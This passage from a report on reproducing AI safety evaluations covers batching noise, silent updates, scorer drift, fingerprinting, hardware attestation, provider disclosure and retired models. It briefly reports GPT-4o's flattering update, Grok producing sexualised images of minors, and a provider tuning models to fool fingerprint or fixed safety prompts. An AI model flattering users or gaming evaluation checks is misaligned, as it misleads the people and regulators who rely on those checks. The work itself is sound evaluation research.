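For safety tests, it matters more whether batching can turn a refusal into compliance. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that it can, but rarely. In the first study, on three small models, the automatic scorer's label changed on 0.51 per cent of the safety items when the batch conditions changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misclassified. Correcting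 for these errors lowered the rate to about 0.16 per cent, although the correction depends on one person's judgement.

In a second study of 15 models, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent per model. The best predictor of a model's share was how often its text changed at all. The type of safety training made no detectable difference. Verdicts changed in both directions, with 159 going from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

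To confirm the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 items whose scores had changed in the first study. The change recurred for 22 of them with standard serving software and for none in batch-invariant mode. Because the items were already known to be unstable, this is good evidence about the cause but not about how common the problem is.

At 0.16 per cent, batching would change less than one verdict in a run of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. At 2.39 per cent, it would change about six. Suppose a model is equally likely to comply with or refuse six of the prompts, and always treats the other 244 the same way. By the variance formula for re-runs given earlier, its refusal rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. Two such models with the same true rate would differ by three or more prompts in about 15 per cent of comparisons. In OpenAI's system card, o1 and GPT-4o differed by three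 prompts. In the invented re-run, 40 verdicts out of 500 changed between March and September, which is far more than this kind of variation would explain.

### The price and limits of deterministic serving

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now have modes that aim to make answers repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks of the Feynman experiment and built on the same kernels.

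These modes do not work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition of determinism. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token. They tested four configurations of vLLM and SGLang. On a Llama model, three of the four met this standard in every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, including those in which only the batch changed. The team also built a serving program, Vosti, which passed all their tests and has a computer-checked proof of determinism. It is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

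Slow speed has been the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic serving. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a deterministic answer could force its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. It suggests this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues' method has since reduced the slowdown. Each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

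The guarantee covers only one deployment, with the same processors, software and tuned settings. An evaluator who serves an open-weight model can record these so that a reader with similar equipment can check an answer bit for bit. A customer of a hosted model cannot turn the mode on. If providers offered it, they could still change their models, but customers could notice a change much more easily, because even one different token in a repeated answer would show that the deployment had changed.

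### Scores followed over months

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to drift by repeating the same tests on OpenAI's models a few months apart. One test asked whether numbers were prime, and critics objected that every number was prime. A model that switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would go from a nearly perfect score to almost zero, even if it could never recognise primes. A refusal test with only harmful prompts has a similar weakness, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. XSTest reduces this risk by including both safe and unsafe prompts.

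In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) report a longer series of tests. They repeatedly tested four OpenAI models over 18 months, using the same prompts and test set. The models had to predict a material's band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. In these evaluations, each model answered every question ten times and the team counted the most common answer, which should have removed much of the chance variation.

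| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| A fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Most of GPT-4o's deviation came from one day, 20 November 2024, when its error changed by nearly half an electronvolt. Venugopal and colleagues attribute this to a change at the endpoint. OpenAI's third GPT-4o snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, has the same date in its name, so the series may combine results from two snapshots. In that case, the jump shows the danger of recording results under a name that doesn't identify the snapshot, but it is little evidence of whether a dated snapshot stays the same.

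The smaller deviations are harder to interpret because the paper mentions both provider updates and built-in randomness as possible causes and does not separate them. To separate them, the team would have needed several complete runs on the same day to measure how much the error varies when nothing has changed. The task also tests knowledge rather than safety, so the percentages do not indicate how much a refusal rate would have changed.

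### Labels for the serving configuration

OpenAI's older interface returns a label called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. The label is supposed to identify the configuration that served the request, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new label as a sign of a change. To see how often the label changes, Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. Each measurement used 100 requests with the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (the starting number for random choices). All requests came from one account in the United States, so any variation in the labels should have come from OpenAI.

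| Model name | Distinct labels | Share of the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

The probability that two responses picked at random from the series for one model name share a label is at most the frequency of the most common label. Even for the most consistent snapshot, they would therefore match less than a fifth of the time. A reader who repeats an old test might need many queries to get the original label again.

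The labels contain some information about the model. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 labels with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94 per cent of that snapshot's labels, and none with the May or November snapshots. This fits OpenAI's statement that the alias points to the August version. If OpenAI had published the labels from its December 2024 refusal tests, and somebody had logged each snapshot's labels at the time, a reader could probably have worked out which GPT-4o snapshot produced the 7.6 per cent.

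The study counted labels but did not compare the answers that came with them, so it did not measure whether safety scores changed too. A label might change because OpenAI moved requests to different hardware or installed a new build of its serving software, and neither necessarily affects a refusal rate. An unchanged label does not prove that the system stayed the same either, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers. Evaluators should still save the labels, which can show that two runs used different configurations, but only repeating the safety test can show whether the difference mattered. The labels may also become unavailable, since OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and its newer interface does not return it.

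### Detecting a change from the outputs

Another approach is to look for changes in the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) does this with a one-letter prompt, "x". Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, for the reasons described above, so the method compares averages over several requests from two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large.

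This method detected changes as small as one step of extra training in copies of open-weight models that the team had deliberately altered. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 and $332 for the two methods the team compared it with.

The team monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. The method flagged 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, which accounted for 147 of the endpoints. That is slightly more than one change per endpoint per year. OpenAI's labels took dozens of values within two months. The two studies covered different endpoints and periods, but the contrast suggests that many label changes have no lasting effect on a model's outputs.

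Many endpoints do not reveal probabilities. Only 23 per cent of those that the team could reach through OpenRouter did. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use what they call border inputs, prompts for which the two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. Let *d* be the difference between the scores that the model gives to these two tokens, and *T* the temperature. If no other token has a realistic chance, the probability of the first is

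1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

With *T* = 0.01 and an exact tie (*d* = 0), each token appears half the time. If an update raises *d* by 0.01, the first token's share rises to 73 per cent. For a prompt where *d* starts at 1, the same update would have no visible effect, because the first token already appears practically every time.

To find border inputs, the team sent short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that got more than one answer. They tested 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found such prompts easily for most endpoints, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also rely only on the model's text.

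An evaluator could publish a few border inputs, with the answers they received, next to a frozen safety test. A reader would send these inputs before rerunning the test. Clearly different answers would suggest that the system had changed since the original run, though the change might not affect safety. If the answers matched, the reader could be more confident that a new safety score described the same system, but not certain, since these inputs might miss some changes.

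### Updates and faults in 2025

Some changes were large enough for providers to acknowledge them. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sudden agreeableness in April 2025 on a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. The update lasted only days, so an evaluator who repeated a test once a month could easily have missed it. A refusal test might not have detected it even if run during those days, because a model can flatter its users and still refuse to help with a crime.

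A model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, altered system prompts caused three incidents with the version of xAI's Grok on X.

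A fault that affects a minority of requests is hard to see in an average. If 16 per cent of requests are randomly sent to a faulty server, and the fault raises their failure rate by 10 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only 1.6 points, or four prompts out of 250. An evaluator could mistake that increase for chance variation. If the transcripts are saved with exact times, readers can see which results might be affected once the provider publishes the dates of the fault.

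### When the scorer changes

Many evaluations send the model's answers to a second endpoint for scoring, and that endpoint can also change over time. For example, the operators of the Perspective API, a hosted classifier that rates how toxic a text is, retrained it from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset whose original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed.

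The new scores also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark that adds models over time, had been running for only about six months. It had scored the outputs of 37 models as they were added, so it had used different versions of the classifier for different models. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the saved outputs with one version, 13 models' toxicity rates changed and 24 moved in the ranking, which lists the least toxic model first. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

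Researchers could make the same mistake by combining old and new scores. In tests based on RealToxicityPrompts, many reused the published scores for the prompts and obtained new ones only for the models' continuations. This made models look less toxic than they did when one version scored both. Readers can correct such errors if the outputs were saved, as Pozzobon's team did, but only by rescoring everything with the current version. Without the old classifier, nobody can check whether the original scores match what it would have given.

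When the scorer is a language model, the rounding differences described above can also change its verdict on a borderline answer. In Kadadekar's manual check, the scorer's mistakes outnumbered real changes in behaviour, so an evaluator should read the answers whose verdicts changed before reporting a small drift. An open-weight scorer that runs in a deterministic mode avoids much of the problem. If the evaluator publishes the deployment details and a hash of the scorer's weights, anyone with the same setup can obtain identical verdicts on the saved answers.

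## Whether published safety results can be tied to the model served

Providers publish reports on their models' safety tests, and customers and regulators use these reports as evidence about the systems they buy or oversee. To apply a report to the model now being served, a reader needs a way to check that this model is the one the provider tested.

Regulators have already faced this problem. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

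### A survey of nine providers and seven hosts

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) surveyed what companies disclose about changes to their models after release. They call an update silent if it materially affects how a system behaves and the company does not disclose it. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine providers that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, such as Replicate and Amazon Bedrock, that serve models from several developers.

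One rater answered 29 questions about each provider, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Four questions applied only to hosts.

| What the provider does | Providers (out of nine) |
|---|---|
| Uses API names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
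| Documents a snapshot name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 (partly) |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Most of these providers test their models and publish numbers, so missing evaluations cannot explain the zeros. The zeros are more reliable than the overall ranking, which runs from 8 points (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37. A different rater might have scored a provider a point or two differently, but a single counterexample would refute a zero, and Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documents for counterexamples.

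The survey measures disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. It also sets a demanding standard for verification, requiring that outsiders be able to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation. A dated model name in an API response does not meet this standard, because the provider writes that name itself.

### From the GPT-5 system card to an API name

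OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants. OpenAI calls the tested systems `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` in the card, but its API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI does not say in the card which snapshot produced the scores, so a reader who wants to repeat a test cannot tell from the card which one to use.

The date in that snapshot's name is the day OpenAI released GPT-5, so the reader might guess that the snapshot is one of the tested systems. Even if the guess is correct, the reader cannot tell whether the API applies the same system prompt and filters as the test did. OpenAI's usage policies do not help, because they apply to the whole service, not to a particular snapshot.

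OpenAI could fix the first break with one sentence that matches each label in the card to a snapshot. Readers would then know which snapshot to request, but they would still have to trust that OpenAI serves the system it tested under that name.

Anthropic came closest to closing the first gap. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, its model names refer to fixed snapshots, even though they no longer include a date. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. A reader who takes the company's word can therefore match many of the results to an API model name.

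Abraham and Bucknall credited Anthropic for this but called it partial. For some tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but customers cannot query those snapshots to check the score.

A tested configuration may also differ from the served one by design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. A customer who repeated the test through the ordinary service would be testing the model and those safeguards together, and might well see more refusals without contradicting the published result.

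### One name, several systems

DeepSeek has offered an API model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Over 19 months, it documented ten releases under that name, which it kept so that customers' software would continue to work. It once upgraded both `deepseek-chat` and a second name, `deepseek-coder`, to the same model, DeepSeek V2.5.

A paper that reports a refusal rate for "deepseek-chat, 2025" could therefore refer to any of several models. If the paper gives the exact test date, a reader can look up the release in DeepSeek's notes. DeepSeek released V2.5 as an open model, so a reader who traced a result to it could download the weights and try to rerun the test. For a closed model, the date would identify the release but not give the reader access to it.

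The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply those filters. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the numerical precision of each model it serves. It says it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Hosts may also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it.

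Most evaluators test a provider's API, but most of the public uses its chat product. Seven of the nine providers have both, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot serves the chat product.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared GPT-5.3 Instant's answers on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API. They used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They asked every question through each route three times with web search and three times without, and collected 4,812 answers within a week.

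Without web search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both tests, and the difference was statistically significant on SafetyBench. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and reversed the ranking of the website and the API on one test. The model also sometimes refused a question in one setting and answered it in another.

Chance explains some of this variation. In one condition, repeated runs gave inconsistent answers to 21 per cent of the questions. The website and the API might also have used different snapshots, because the API name in the study, `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, is an alias. Encarnación and colleagues wanted to compare the two services as people encounter them, including any hidden instructions and moderation, so the cause matters less for their purpose. Their results are a good reason not to present an API score as a measurement of ChatGPT.

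### Terms that restrict testing

A reader who has found the right model name may not have permission to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found clauses that restrict benchmarking, or could be read that way, in six of the nine providers' terms of service. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them.

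The count of six depends on a wide reading of those broader rules. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university group that repeats a published refusal test. But a provider that can close the group's account has some power over the group even if it never uses the clause.

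Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academics, who might have to disclose their methods and notify the provider. Without a safe harbour, another advantage of saved transcripts is that readers can re-analyse them without opening an account.

### Content-hashed versions

Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator can publish the hash with a safety test, and a reader can later request the same version. None of the other providers or hosts in the survey offered an equivalent.

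Abraham and Bucknall write that this lets an evaluator verify that the served version is bit-identical to the tested one, but the evaluator has to trust Replicate. A reader sees a hash and some answers and cannot compute one from the other, so Replicate could in principle display the old hash while running different files. If the weights are open, the reader can rely less on Replicate by downloading and hashing the files, running the model, and comparing its answers with Replicate's.

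The hash also covers only the packaged files. If the packaged program downloads something or calls another service when it runs, the download or the service can change without changing the hash. The hash doesn't cover the processors that run the package either, and they can cause small differences in the answers.

### Hardware attestation

A provider could offer stronger proof by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how this could tie each answer to a configuration without revealing the weights:

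1. The provider loads the weights and serving software into the protected environment.
2. The hardware records a hash of what the provider loaded.
3. The hardware issues an attestation report, which links that record to a signing key available only inside the environment.
4. The model answers a request, and the software signs the answer with the key.
5. The reader checks that the signature matches the key and that the key matches the report.

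To connect the answer to a safety evaluation, the reader also needs the report from the original test. If the provider has changed the weights or any other part of the recorded configuration, the two reports will differ.

The report is only as reliable as the hardware that issues it, so the reader has to trust the maker of the processor, as well as trusting the provider to set the system up correctly. Attestation makes later tampering detectable, but it offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation process. It also does not cover a filter that runs outside the protected environment.

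Attestation could also flag changes that don't affect safety. OpenAI's configuration labels changed often even for dated snapshots, and an attestation report that covered every detail of the serving software might change just as often. A report that covered only the weights would change less often but would miss a new system prompt. Providers could publish separate hashes for the weights, prompts, filters and software, which would at least show which part had changed.

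Ristea and Mavroudis say cost is the main obstacle. Commercial services would need suitable hardware, considerable engineering work and a key-management system, which does not yet exist for AI. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more experimental alternative, would let a provider prove that it used a model with a particular hash, again without revealing the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post on progress in "provable inference", which suggests at least one large provider is interested in the problem.

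### Fingerprints from outside, and evaluators inside

Behavioural fingerprinting, which includes the border inputs described earlier, does not need the provider's help. It gives a probability that the system is unchanged, and using more prompts can make that estimate more reliable.

Telling two models apart is easier than confirming that one snapshot has stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy using eight queries. A method for confirming that a snapshot is unchanged must ignore harmless variation in the serving system but still detect small changes that matter.

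Readers do not have to trust the provider to report changes honestly, but the method works best when the provider is not trying to defeat it. A provider that knows the prompts could tune a new model to answer them as the old one did. This is a problem for a frozen artifact because readers can repeat the check only if the prompts are public.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of prompts. One would be public, so that anyone could repeat the check, and an evaluator would keep the other private and replace it periodically. If only the answers to the private prompts changed, that would suggest the provider had adapted to the public ones. Readers would have to trust whoever held the private set. The evaluator would also have to make the queries look like ordinary traffic, for instance by using several accounts and locations, which some providers' terms may not allow.

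A provider can also give an outside evaluator access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the relevant information itself because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

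An evaluator with enough access could check whether the production servers use the same weights, filters and system prompts that were tested. The public would have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The check would also be out of date after the next update, unless the evaluator kept monitoring the system.

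### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, for comment. The draft sets out voluntary practices, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its own guide, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the Network's first on best practice.

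The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the judge's logs. They should record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, and the generation and scoring settings. They should also state whether the model's safeguards were on and give any known details of how the provider serves it. With these records, a reader could distinguish a test of Opus 5.5 with production safeguards from one without them.

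The guide also warns that a fault or a compressed copy of the weights can degrade a model's performance. It advises evaluators to run a few items first and check that the results broadly agree with the developer's scores or other published ones. This helps find a broken setup, but it is less useful for an evaluator who wants to check the developer's scores, because a disagreement could mean that either the setup or the developer's figure is wrong.

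For a hosted model, the recorded version is usually only the provider's name for it, so an evaluator can follow the guidance completely and still not know which weights produced the responses.

In NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) define a model as its architecture and parameters. They exclude filters and other parts of the served system because they found too little literature on documenting whole systems to support a standard. A provider could therefore complete the draft's model template accurately without mentioning a filter that blocks half of all harmful requests. The draft is voluntary, and NIST plans to submit a final version as a proposal for an international standard.

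In November, NIST opened further draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but providers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer that keeps its own weights and serving software can repeat a test internally, but this does not let an outsider repeat it.

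The Code and the AI Act also attach duties to "material" or "substantial" changes, terms that Abraham and Bucknall consider too vague. They propose three more specific triggers. A large change in capabilities or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a system prompt or filter, would require the provider to disclose it within a set time.

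A frozen refusal test could serve as the fixed set of prompts. In the invented example of 500 prompts, the refusal rate fell from 94 to 90 per cent, and a regulator with a three-point threshold would require a new evaluation whatever the cause. The regulator would still have to choose the threshold, and Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They warn that providers might optimise for the chosen prompts while behaviour on other prompts changed, and suggest replacing the tests regularly or giving qualified auditors access to private ones.

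## Cases in which the tested model was retired

Once a provider retires a hosted model, regulators and other outsiders can no longer check a published score by running the same prompts on the model through the provider. The checks they can still do depend on which records the evaluator saved and whether anyone outside the provider has the weights.

### Ten of fifteen models gone in ten weeks

Dipankar Sarkar's *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* documents one such case. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar tested how consistently language models analyse prompts written for AI systems. Each model listed and labelled the rules, conditions and other parts of each prompt two to five times. Like a refusal test, the study depended on hosted models, although it was not about safety.

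Sarkar measured the agreement between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one run lists A, B and C, and another lists A, B and D, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Eight models completed enough prompts to be ranked.

On 17 August, Sarkar queried all 15 models named in the study, including some that had failed and some tried only as substitutes. Ten no longer responded, including four in the ranking. According to the error messages, three of the ten were retired on 16 June and the other seven on 15 July. The four ranked models were no longer available about five to seven weeks after Sarkar measured them. All the models came through one commercial provider, so the study cannot show how quickly models disappear elsewhere.

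### What 293 saved outputs still allowed

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made several kinds of re-analysis possible without the models. One examined why repeated answers differed. On average, 49 per cent of the disagreements involved lists with different numbers or types of parts. Only 19 per cent involved the same structure under different labels, so a program that standardised the labels would have resolved less than a fifth of them.

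Sarkar also checked whether consistent answers were correct. The test prompts contained marked rules that an ordinary program could extract exactly, which provided an answer key. On average, the models found 86 per cent of the marked parts. Nearly one in five of the parts they reported as copied from the prompt matched no marking in it. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the smaller Ministral 3 (0.80 against 0.77) but found fewer of the marked parts (84 per cent against 94). The provider has since retired Ministral 3, so without the saved lists Sarkar could not have made this comparison through the same endpoint.

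Mistakes in the analysis were also visible from the outputs. Sarkar had tried to work out how many runs a user must average before the number of parts in a list settles. The documentation described the tolerance as relative to the long-run average, but the code applied an absolute tolerance of 0.05 parts. For a list of 18 parts, a 5 per cent tolerance would be 0.9 parts. Under the documented rule, 80 of 98 combinations of model and prompt settled before their last run, but under the rule in the code only 50 did. Every combination also passed at its last run, because the code then compared the average of all the runs with itself.

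Sarkar had measured some combinations more than once. For these, the published ranking used the results from the campaign with the larger budget. Using the earliest results instead, which would have been equally reasonable, changed the figures for four of the eight models. It also lowered the share of combinations in which every run gave the same labels from 27.6 to 20.5 per cent. A reader with only the final table could not have discovered how much it depended on this choice.

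The archive contains no raw outputs for gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because Sarkar added the option to save them partway through the study. The provider still served that model in August, so Sarkar could have collected new outputs. Replacing missing outputs from one of the retired models would have been harder.

### What the saved outputs could not settle

Sarkar used a bootstrap to test whether the ranking depended on the particular prompts. This meant drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, scoring every model on that set and ranking the models again. Sarkar did this 10,000 times and counted how often each model kept its place.

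| Place | Model | Prompts | Average agreement | Kept its place | On 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | Retired |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | Retired |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | Available |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | Retired |
| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | Available |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | Available |
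| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | Retired |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | Available |

Only the last two places in the ranking are firm. MiniMax M2.1 ranked first based on only three prompts. Running it on the other 19 would test whether it deserves that place, but the provider has retired both M2.1 and its closest competitor, Gemma 3. The provider still serves gpt-oss:120b, but that model's position hardly needs checking.

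The failure of DeepSeek V3.1 is also unexplained. It returned no usable answer in 27 logged attempts, and an early version of the study concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, were "structurally inaccessible". Sarkar later noticed that the harness cut off any request after 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering could easily take longer. Repeating the requests with a longer limit could test this, but DeepSeek V3.1 is no longer available from the provider, and the failed attempts left no answers to analyse. Sarkar withdrew the claim, which five successful runs of GLM-4.7 had already partly contradicted.

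Evaluators could make such failures easier to diagnose by logging how long each failed request ran and whether the harness or the provider ended it.

Retirement also limited a follow-up study. Sarkar gave 11 models a harder task, using real prompts with no markings, to see whether the models would rank in the same order as before. Only four of the original eight were still available. Their order was broadly similar on both tasks, but four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

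### Old limits on newer models

While looking into the DeepSeek failures, Sarkar tested how a limit on output length affected 11 models that the provider still served. Four were from the original ranking, and most of the others were newer. Sarkar gave each model the same prompt twice, with limits of 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. At the lower limit, eight models ran out of tokens before producing a valid answer. All eight produced valid answers at the higher limit.

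Long reasoning seems the likely cause, but it does not fully explain the results. Two of the three models that passed under both limits produced no visible reasoning. The third, GLM-5.2, wrote 4,372 characters of reasoning, more than several of the models that failed. The experiment used only one prompt per model, so it cannot show how often such failures would occur in a full evaluation. The original study had no token limit, so a token limit cannot have caused its failures.

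The result is still a warning for anyone who replaces a retired model with its successor and keeps the old settings. The successor might use the whole token limit on reasoning and return an empty answer. In a refusal test, an empty answer contains no harmful instructions, so a judge that doesn't check for empty answers might count it as a refusal and make the newer model look safer than it is.

A time limit can cause the same problem. One of the 11 models, Nemotron 3 Ultra, needed 77.7 seconds even with the higher token limit, so the original harness would have recorded a connection failure.

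According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. A frozen harness that always sets the temperature to zero could therefore test an older Claude model but not its replacement. If an evaluator removes the setting only for the newer model, the comparison no longer uses the same sampling for both. A newer version of Anthropic's API rejects the temperature setting for every model.

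### Hosting the retired models again

Sarkar writes that half the ranking now rests on "subjects nobody can re-examine". That is true of the models as this provider served them, but the study describes all eight as open models. Retiring an endpoint does not delete copies of the weights that others have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can host it again.

The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. The tested version of Gemma 3 has 12 billion weights, which take up about 24 GB at 16 bits each and fit on one large graphics processor. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 GB even at eight bits each, so a researcher would have to rent a server with several such processors.

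A new host might use a different numerical precision or different serving software, and Sarkar could not verify which weights had produced the original responses.

How much these differences matter depends on the question. A re-hosted Gemma 3 could be good evidence of how well the model finds marked rules, especially if the researcher tried more than one numerical precision. It would be a poorer guide to how consistently the original endpoint answered, because the serving software affects how much answers vary. On a fully deterministic server at temperature zero, every model would give the same answer each time it received the same prompt, so the models could not be ranked by consistency. A re-hosted DeepSeek V3.1 could show whether the model can do the task and how long its answers are, but not how fast the provider's machines ran in June.

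A researcher could run the original prompts several times on the re-hosted model and compare the new outputs with the saved ones. If the new outputs resembled the saved ones as closely as the saved ones resembled each other, the researcher would have some reason to treat the re-hosted model as equivalent to the original for this task.

When a provider retires a closed model, outsiders cannot host it themselves and usually have to test a successor. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl in which models answered moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. For GPT-4o, it used the same August 2024 snapshot and the original prompts, with 1,000 requests per dilemma. The original experiment had also tested the reasoning model o1-mini, which OpenAI had since retired, so the new one used o3-mini as the closest successor.

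### Retirement among other causes of failure

Other researchers had lost access to a tested model before Sarkar did. According to Sarkar, Johnson and Obradovich reported in 2024 that they could no longer submit the prompts from their published study because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003. Readers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could generate the answers again.

*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) found that text-davinci-003 shared resources in a way that broadly resembled human altruism when it played a dictator game, an experiment in which one player decides how much to give another. The paper proposed repeating the experiments over time and on more models to trace how such behaviour develops. Researchers can still add newer models to the series, but if they improve the experiment, they cannot run the improved version on text-davinci-003,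 so the earliest results will no longer be fully comparable with the rest.

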